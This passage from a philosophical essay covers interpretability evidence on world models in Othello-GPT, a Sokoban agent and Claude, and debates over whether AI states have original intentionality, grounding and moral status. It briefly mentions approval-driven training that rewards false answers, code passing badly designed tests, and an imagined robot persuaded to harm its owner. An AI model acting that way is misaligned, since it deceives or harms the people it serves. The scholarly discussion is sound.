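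In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game could reach. The model did even better on these, averaging 0.06 errors against a baseline of 2.59. A network that had only stored good responses to familiar positions would have had none for these boards. Changing one entry in a giant lookup table would also change only one choice, whereas editing one disc changed a whole set of the model's moves in the way the rules require.

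Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, which adds the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" left an average of 0.02.

The network may also rely on something other than the board. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probe needed to read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. But editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to combine at least two methods.

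In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision, and describe this as considerably stronger evidence than earlier work had provided. This shows that the result is not limited to one small network, but the evidence that a network *uses* the board still comes mainly from the edits.

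### Plans in a network that nobody gave a model

Richens and colleagues recovered world models from agents that had learned explicit ones, but did not show how agents trained without an explicit model would manage. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines such an agent, trained by reward over 250 million moves to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. A careless push can strand a box permanently, so thinking ahead helps. The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these numbers three times before each move.

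Bush and colleagues said that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They looked for two kinds of information that such an agent might store about each square. One was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. The other was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

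Linear probes predicted both far better from the network than similar probes did from the raw board. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a single square did almost as well as one also given the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. The agent therefore seems to store its prediction about a square in the part of the network that corresponds to that square.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths change as the network ran. In one example, the agent began with an obvious but impossible route and replaced it with a longer one. Several paths grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

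The arrows might still have been a by-product of some other way of choosing moves. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the states from which they had read the arrows, and this made the agent form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen. These states also appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to do better with extra time to compute.

So an agent can learn to plan even if its designers give it no explicit model to plan with. It must have some information about how pushes change the board, or it could not reject an impossible route. But the probes decode what the agent expects to do on this board, which is much less than a table of what every action would do in every state.

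### Counting characters to the end of a line

Printed text often has lines of limited width. If a line has room for 50 characters and a writer has used 46, a space and "cat" will just fit, but a space and "horse" will not. A language model that continues such a text has to predict whether the next word will fit, but its input is a sequence of tokens of various lengths, not an image of the page.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line. The activations for different counts lie along a curve, with neighbouring counts close together, and particular features respond to particular stretches of the curve, much as place cells respond to places. Later parts of the network twist this curve to compare the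 count with the line width, which gives the distance left. Interventions on the activations supported this account. The researchers also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count.

The count is a good example of usable information that the model's users would never see. A 2026 study from the same company then examined whether a model that uses a count to break a line uses the same internal state when someone asks how long the line is.

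### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, and averages the answer over 1,000 texts:

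*J*_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t* ], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Combining *J*_ℓ with the weights of the last step gives one direction for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The J-space is the set of combinations of a few such directions.

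In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was active in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

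Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swap didn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also identified the intermediate step without the lens, by averaging activations over questions that implied the same thing in different words. The J-space part of the result explained only 10 to 15% of its variance, but swapping this part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping all the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the rest from influencing the J-space. Most of the information that could be decoded about the intermediate step therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

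The model could use the same information for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed what it said about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable over a wider range of questions, succeeding in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

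Other tasks did not depend on the J-space even when the relevant word was in it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do so, it must have used information about the language other than what the lens had found.

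The line-breaking task separated the two even more clearly. When Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When someone asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. Dennett's comparison with Kissinger and his press secretary fits this result well. The model has to count characters for both tasks, but different states control the report and the line break.

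Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers and tested the model on 14 kinds of task. The model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but did much worse at questions that required unstated intermediate steps. Its arithmetic suffered less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

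The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes some information available to many processes at once through a "global workspace". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also do not claim that it has the brain's architecture, because they did not find clearly separate modules and because information passes through its layers only once per token. They regard the lens as incomplete, partly because it can be used to identify only concepts that have a single token. Partly for this reason, they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would reveal every plan a model might carry out.

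Anthropic built the models and ran the study, so outside scrutiny is important. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts it invited, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that the study was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. The researchers also released their code, and anyone can try the lens on open models.

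### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can change a network's output exactly as predicted and still be misleading about how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an edit may work by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the unedited network does not use for the task.

A toy network with three internal numbers shows how this can happen. The first, *a*, is 1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The second, *b*, affects the choice of verb but is 0 for every ordinary sentence. The third, *c*, is also 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and it normally determines the verb. The network chooses a singular verb when

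*c* + 2*b* > 0.

Suppose a researcher doesn't know this and patches the sum *a* + *b* from a singular sentence into a plural one, changing *a* and *b* equally. The sum has to rise from −1 to 1, so each number rises by 1. Now *b* is 1 and *c* is still −1, so *c* + 2*b* is 1, and the network switches to a singular verb. The researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses *a* + *b* to track the subject's number, when it uses *c*. The patch changed the verb through *b*, which carries no information about the subject's number, while *a* carries that information but affects nothing.

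She could discover the mistake by patching *a* and *b* separately. Neither patch has an effect on its own, because nothing responds to *a* and *b* is 0 in both sentences. Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers need additional evidence of this sort when they use such edits, not that they should give up on them.

The objection is most serious when the output has only two possible values, since many disturbances could switch one to the other. A dormant pathway is much less likely to explain the results for Othello-GPT, because it would have to turn any edited board into the right set of legal moves, and training would be unlikely to produce such a pathway if the network never used it. It is also a less likely explanation for the swap of "France" for "China", because one change produced different, correct answers to different questions.

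### Matching any network to any algorithm

To say that Othello-GPT keeps track of a board, we need a map from its activations to positions on the board. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* define a network as implementing an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable would have.

This criterion is too easy to satisfy if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. The paper even found such maps for language models that had random weights and could not do the task. The map then performs the computation itself, much as an overly powerful probe does.

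Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple maps, and most use linear ones. Nanda and colleagues' edit to Othello-GPT adds a single vector at each layer, so it is less open to the objection than Li and colleagues' original edit, which relied on a non-linear probe. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction comes from an assumption about how networks encode information, not from causal abstraction itself. Without that assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. The assumption matters for the character count, because shifting the activations in a straight line can move them off the curve on which the counts lie.

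Another safeguard is to fix the map before choosing the test. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed their lens from ordinary text before using it in experiments on spiders, countries and line lengths, so they could not have adjusted it to make each experiment succeed. This makes a meaningless match much less likely, though it doesn't prove that their directions are exactly the ones the model uses.

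### When the state itself is wrong

With these safeguards, all four cases give good evidence of usable information, which is all the minimal condition requires of a network's internal states. Misrepresentation requires more. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the simple example of a network that compares pairs of items, such as faces with the same or different expressions. One of its states normally tracks whether a pair matches. If that state takes the value for "same" when the faces differ, and the network then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents the faces and that this helps explain the mistake.

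Othello-GPT meets this standard when someone edits its internal representation of the board. It then represents a disc as black when the moves so far have made it white, and it predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. The error is artificial, like that of an ant on stilts. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games would allow a more natural test, since its top prediction is illegal about 5% of the time. A researcher could look for games in which the probe misclassifies a disc, correct that disc in the activations, and check whether the model's top prediction is then legal.

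The illusions in the line-breaking task are closer to natural errors, because the text itself disrupts the count, without any intervention on the activations. If restoring the correct count also restored the correct line break, this case would fully meet Harding's third criterion.

The Sokoban agent is harder to judge because its states concern what it is going to do. If an experimenter inserts a plan to push a box left and the agent carries it out, the prediction comes true, so steering the agent doesn't show that its plans can be false. A better candidate for a false plan is the impossible route that the agent first considered, which included pushes that walls or other boxes would have blocked. But the agent may only have been trying the route out, as a person can consider a chess move without believing that it will work. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to find a plan that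 the agent acted on and that failed because one of the agent's states was wrong about the board.

The swaps in Claude are the clearest case of one wrong state having several consequences. When researchers swap "France" for "China", the model gives the wrong capital, language and continent, and a single mistake about the country explains all three errors. The same pattern distinguished a wrong record of a burrow from saliva that flows when no food comes. As in Othello, though, the researchers introduced the mistake, and a successful swap does not show how often the model's own wrong answers arise in the same way.

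## Whether an artificial agent's representations are its own

Replacing Claude's internal representation of France with that of China changes the capital, language and continent the model gives in its answers, so it is natural to say that the altered state is about China. A sceptic can accept this result and still deny that the state is about anything in its own right, since people wrote the training text, chose the training method and read the answers. Perhaps the state is about China only because people use it that way, as they do the word "China" on a map.

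### Borrowed aboutness

A thing has *derived* intentionality if its makers or users make it about something, and *original* or intrinsic intentionality if it is about something in its own right. Dennett and Haugeland's example is the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink marks are about Napoleon only because they belong to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him. The example may seem to show that the speakers' beliefs have original intentionality, and that all other meaning comes from states like these.

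A machine can do a lot with its information and still seem to have only derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland imagined a computer that contains an encyclopaedia and answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were talking to someone, but the system would still be a tool. A chess computer even has a goal that conflicts with its user's, since it tries to win, and some of its states are about positions on the board. But its makers gave it that goal, so one may feel that the aboutness of its states comes from them too. Dennett and Haugeland remarked that this reasoning is persuasive but is not really an argument.

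### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough by itself to give a machine intentionality. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he did not, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story.

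Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything the computer does, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

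According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is too quick, because part of a person can use information that the person cannot report, as in Lackner and Garrett's experiment, which played a different recording in each ear. The man's ignorance therefore does not prove that nothing in him has information about hamburgers. Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. This reply mostly restates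 his conclusion. His better argument is that his stomach also processes information under some descriptions, so anyone who credits the Chinese subsystem with understanding must explain why the stomach does not understand anything.

Part of the dispute is about what understanding is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle linked understanding to consciousness, and critics who reject that link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

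The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle imagined himself in the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he knows neither fact, so he thought the robot had no intentional states. He also observed that anyone who makes this reply concedes that cognition is more than manipulating symbols, since they add causal relations with the outside world.

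Dretske, Millikan and Shea would all willingly make this concession. On their theories, content depends on how a system's states are connected to the world and how they came to play their role, so no program is enough for it. They can therefore agree with Searle about programs but still hold that a robot's states could have content. For them, it doesn't matter what the man inside the robot knows, just as it doesn't matter that no single neuron in a monkey's brain understands what movement is.

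Searle described brains as machines and left open whether Martians with a different chemistry, or an artificial nervous system, could have intentionality. They would need causal powers equal to those of the brain, but he did not specify which powers these are. He compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Biologists can check whether another chemical can replace chlorophyll because they know what photosynthesis produces, but we have no similar test for original intentionality.

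### The coin machine that moved to Panama

Dennett thought the contrast between original and derived intentionality was a mistake. His best-known argument starts with an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. In Dennett and Haugeland's description, the machine enters a state, Q, when it accepts a coin, and we might say that Q means "a US quarter is here now". The machine makes mistakes, because some slugs (worthless metal discs) put it into Q and some real quarters do not. If one kind of slug became common, the owners might pay for a better detector. Otherwise they would accept a few losses, since no detector is foolproof.

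Quarters and good slugs produce Q by the same physical process, so nothing inside the machine makes Q mean "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug". We call the machine a quarter detector, and its response to a slug a mistake, because its designers, owners and users want it to collect quarters.

Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa on the same metal blanks as the US quarter, so an ordinary vending machine cannot distinguish them. The machine works as before, but its new owner wants quarter-balboas. Accepting one, which would have been a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

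The first balboa the machine accepts is a less clear case. The machine might have correctly detected a balboa, or it might have mistaken it for a quarter out of habit. Giving the machine a memory, such as a counter that reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States, doesn't obviously help settle which. Dennett, following Millikan, says the answer depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise selected it for its ability to detect balboas, the first acceptance was correct. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance meant nothing, but later ones could be about balboas once someone had noticed that the machine was useful and put it to work.

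Searle and Fodor could accept all this, because they thought that a vending machine has only derived intentionality. But Dennett applied the same reasoning to people. Suppose Jones thinks he sees a horse. We then move him to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, a different species that looks just like them. When Jones sees a schmorse, he may wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought there is no such fact beyond what the function of Jones's state can determine, just as there is none for the machine.

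Dennett made the same point with a shopping list. The marks on a paper list have derived intentionality. If the shopper memorises the items instead, something in her brain does the job the ink did, and he held that it is about milk and eggs in exactly the same way.

### A robot built to guard its owner

One could reply that the brain has purposes of its own and paper does not. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) used another story to ask where the brain's purposes come from. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until 2401 in a hibernation capsule. She can't rely on her descendants to look after it, so she builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Because she will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and bargain with rival robots. Another robot may even persuade it to take up projects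 that harm her.

If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then this robot never really plans anything, and its states are about energy sources only because its owner needed protection. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. By the same reasoning, our own intentionality is derived too, and Dennett accepted this conclusion.

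The woman had intentions for her robot, whereas natural selection has none. Dennett agreed that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. Still, it can favour a trait for one of its effects rather than another. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically. Selection can therefore give a state a function that no one intended.

Dennett also concluded that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, since a change in a state's function could change its meaning without our noticing. He held that when two accounts of a state's function fit the facts equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

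Dennett's argument is strong against the idea that the inside of a head settles what its thoughts are about, but he uses "derived" for two different relations. The sentence about Napoleon gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts about him. A brain state cannot get its meaning from natural selection in this way, because natural selection has no thoughts. One can therefore agree with Dennett that human aboutness depends on function and selection, and still call it original because it does not depend on anyone else's thoughts. His robot would then be a mixed case, since it would start with functions its owner gave it and acquire others as it learned.

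### How others resisted Dennett's conclusion

Searle insisted that the difference between minds and other things must be intrinsic to them. Otherwise, an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He thought that when we say an automatic door "knows" when to open, we are only extending our own intentionality to our tools. On Dennett's view, meaning depends partly on what selection favoured, which is a matter of history and not up to the observer. But his view also implies that some questions about meaning have no answer, and many philosophers found this hard to accept about their own thoughts.

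The philosopher Saul Kripke expressed the underlying intuition in a discussion of Wittgenstein. He suggested that surely I know directly that by "plus" I mean addition, not some odd rule that agrees with addition in every sum I have done so far. But Jones would feel equally sure of what he meant by "horse" before and after his move, so this feeling can't show which animal his thought is about.

Fodor tried to explain error without mentioning purposes, by arguing that mistaken thoughts depend on correct ones but not vice versa. If someone mistakes a cow for a horse, the cow causes her to think "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would cause that thought even if cows never did. Dennett objected that this does not show that the thought means "horse" rather than "horse or anything that looks like one".

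Dretske's answer matters most for neural networks. He told Dennett that one could in principle build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it when first made. The functions that the engineers planned would belong to the engineers, but a state that gained its role through the machine's own experience could have a function that nobody assigned. Dennett replied that if learning can do this, so can natural selection, which is also a process of trial and error.

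A trained language model fits Dretske's description fairly well. Engineers choose the text and what the model has to predict, but they don't decide which direction in its activations should stand for spiders. Training gives that direction its role. This leaves open whether the direction's function concerns spiders or only the word "spider".

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes leads only to other strings, and nothing connects any of them to the world. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to sensory representations, which would pick out things by their shapes and other features. Other symbols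 could then get their meaning from descriptions that use the connected ones. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone what a zebra is.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, but it has never seen the things the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander itself. Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, and argued that a system with access only to forms cannot learn meaning.

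They also predicted that the octopus would eventually fail, for instance when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, noted that language models often give plausible replies to questions like this, so in their version of the story the islanders might never notice the change. The worry remains, however, that even perfect replies might mean something only to the islander, as in Searle's Chinese room.

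One response is that a speaker can refer to something without having encountered it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two versions of this argument, one by Mandelkern and Linzen and one by Koch. A student can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because her use of his name traces back to people who knew him. The names in a model's training text have similar histories, so the model's uses of them may refer to the same people and things.

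This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reference requires direct contact. But it establishes less about the model's internal states, because a photocopier can also pass on Peano's name without any of its states being about him.

Rhee similarly objects that the history of a word does not explain how a model uses it. For example, a model has to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He argues that referring to something usually involves a "profile" of abilities, such as distinguishing it from other things, accepting corrections and carrying on a conversation about it. People's dealings with the world leave patterns in their language, and training turns these into stable numerical relations. The connected changes that followed the swap of France for China are good evidence for something like this. Rhee calls the result derivative, language-mediated reference, and does not claim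 that models refer as humans do. But a state can have a derivative origin without depending on readers for its meaning now, much as a student's thoughts about Peano come from other people's words but are still hers.

### Whether training gives a model functions in the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguished five things that people call grounding. One is a connection between a representation and the thing it is about. The others connect a representation to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversational partner's understanding or to a store of knowledge. They argued that only the first kind solves the problem, because the others do not explain how any representation is about the world. On this view, Harnad's solution is incomplete, since the sensory representations it relies on need grounding too.

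Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrated this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. If millions of people had the implant, engineers could train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect words with sights, sounds and movements in great detail. Yet, like a language model, it would learn only from other people's contact with the world. They concluded that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

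They did not think resemblance is enough either. Given a few examples of colour words paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, GPT-3 could produce suitable codes for other colour words. This suggests that it represents colour words in an arrangement similar to that of the colours themselves. But, as the subway map example showed, one thing can match another without being about it.

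Instead, they relied on information about the world and a history that supplies a function, the two ingredients that Dretske and Millikan had emphasised. They argued that a model gets the information through a kind of testimony. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. On their account, a model receives information that people pass on in the same way.

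Harnad rejected this comparison because people who learn about uranium from descriptions already understand some words through their own experience, and a model has no such words to start from. Whether this difference matters depends on whether content requires experience of one's own or only the right information and function, and the uranium example does not settle that.

The function is harder to establish, because the model's immediate task is to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. If the raters prefer true answers, the model's success partly depends on the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that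 producing true statements then becomes one of the model's functions, and that a false statement is a misrepresentation. They thought examples in a prompt could temporarily set a similar standard, even in a model without this training.

The argument has a gap, because a function of the whole model need not be a function of any state inside it. According to Rhee, the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière published in 2026 requires internal states themselves to have acquired the function of carrying information through a history of selection. To show this for one state, researchers could compare copies of a model saved at different points in training. They would need evidence that the state gained its influence on the answers *because* it tracked the relevant fact.

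A second difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe. Suppose they judge 1,000 statements and are wrong about 50. Rewarding agreement with the raters has the same effect as rewarding truth for the other 950, but for those 50 it rewards false answers. Millikan took the pull of the bacterium's magnet to be about oxygen-poor water because reaching that water had helped its ancestors. In this kind of training, approval helps the model whether or not its answer is true, so her method seems to imply that the model's states are about what raters will approve of. Training that runs the model's code and checks the result is a better case for a function that concerns facts, although incorrect code can pass a badly designed test.

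Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only the connection to things is relevant, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

### Text, the world and tools

A model's state can carry information about both text and the world, since what people write depends on how things are. We can find out which the model relies on by looking at cases where they differ. For example, Napoleon was about average height for his time, but many people have written that he was very short. A state that tracked only what people usually write would favour "short". A model that gives the right answer has also learned it from text, but so has a historian who works from documents. The important difference is between a model that can use some texts to correct others, as the historian does, and one that only repeats the most common claim.

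Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on text can use information about something the text never describes. But most of its training games were never played on a physical board, so its internal representation of the board is about the state of a game rather than any particular object.

A language model on its own also cannot track changes in the world. When the temperature in a greenhouse falls, the model's weights stay the same. But if a program lets the model read a thermometer and switch on a heater, its activations can depend on the present temperature, and its success depends on what happens in the greenhouse. If an experimenter secretly gave it readings from a different day, the plants might freeze. By this test, the agent has usable information about the greenhouse that the model alone lacks. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that since 2023 language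 models have become more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools, which makes this the more important case in practice.

Searle could treat the greenhouse agent as another robot with a man inside, who receives symbols from a thermometer without knowing where they come from. His opponents can answer that the agent's states have the right causal connections regardless of what the man knows. But these connections don't determine whose purposes the agent serves. The owner wants the plants to live, and the agent may have no needs of its own that the heater meets.

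### Beliefs and desires in language models

A person's beliefs and desires usually have contents that a whole sentence can express, such as that it is cold or that the plants should live. Some researchers have recently asked whether language models have states of this kind.

In "Deflating Deflationism" (2025), Alex Grzankowski and colleagues examined two arguments that language models have no mental states at all. The first is that their apparently intelligent behaviour often breaks down when a task changes slightly. The second is that the behaviour can be explained by its origins, such as training to predict text. They found neither argument decisive. They defended the modest position that our ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives some reason to credit models with beliefs, desires and knowledge, provided that we understand these in undemanding terms. They advised much more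 caution about consciousness.

Explaining how a system came about does not by itself settle whether it has beliefs. Natural selection explains why a fox hunts, but the fox may still hunt because it is hungry and has heard a vole. Similarly, an explanation from training would count against a model having beliefs only if it left nothing for those beliefs to explain. Intervening on the model's internal states is therefore more informative than observing that it predicts text. Still, showing that a model has beliefs in an undemanding sense may not settle whether they have original intentionality, if the sceptic's objection is that this sense of belief is too weak.

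In a 2025 paper on "propositional interpretability", David Chalmers proposed interpreting AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. An ideal method would log what a system believes, wants and supposes as it runs. Existing tools are still some way from this. A probe or a sparse autoencoder may show that the concept "spider" is active, but not whether the model believes there is a spider, is considering the possibility or has just denied it. The Sokoban agent's impossible route raised a similar problem, because the agent may only have been trying it out. To identify a belief, researchers would have to find out both what the state represents and how the rest of the system uses it.

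### The link to moral status

If artificial agents have beliefs and desires of their own, how we treat them may matter for their sake. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that, on a wide range of theories, some language agents have beliefs and desires. Language agents are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of acting. In one simulation from 2023, for example, characters in a small town stored their observations and plans as English sentences, and one of them organised a Valentine's Day party. Many theories of wellbeing hold that someone's life goes better when their desires are satisfied, so such agents might have wellbeing even if they are not conscious.

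The sentences in the character's memory resemble Dennett's shopping list. The character uses the information in them, since it would act differently if someone changed the entry about the party. Dennett could say the entry is about a party in the same way as a list in someone's head is about its contents, while Searle would say it is about a party only to the people who can read it. The argument for wellbeing therefore depends on the dispute about derived intentionality, and also on whether a desire matters morally if nobody feels anything when it is frustrated.

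In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues discussed two ways an AI system might qualify for moral status. It might be conscious, or it might be a sufficiently robust agent, able to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. They argued that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will qualify in the near future, though they did not claim that any already do. They also argued that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

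In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes the common view that a being matters morally if and only if it is sentient, which he treats as the same as being conscious. He doubts that the right program would make a present-day computer conscious. According to a familiar argument, if artificial parts gradually replaced someone's neurons and functioned exactly as the neurons had, her experience would not fade. Godfrey-Smith replies that no replacement would function *exactly* as a neuron does, because its timing, for example, would differ slightly, and such differences could add up.

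Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness depends on how nervous systems combine signals between individual cells with larger rhythms of electrical activity. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, and used a reward circuit in the brain to make the smaller one more attractive. Rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second in the flies' brains then became linked to the smaller object's flicker. This is evidence about attention, which Godfrey-Smith conjectures is connected to felt experience. His proposal is still more specific than Searle's appeal to the causal powers of the brain. If he is right, we have more reason for moral caution about flies than about today's computers, whatever programs they run.

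The minimal condition does not show which of these positions is right. Lackner and Garrett's experiment suggests that people can use information without being aware of it. The governor of a steam engine uses information about speed, but the factory owner is the one who wants the engine to run steadily. The condition also does not distinguish original from derived intentionality. Dennett's coin machine uses the same information about a coin's size and weight in Panama as in the United States, but what counts as a mistake depends on who put the machine there and why.
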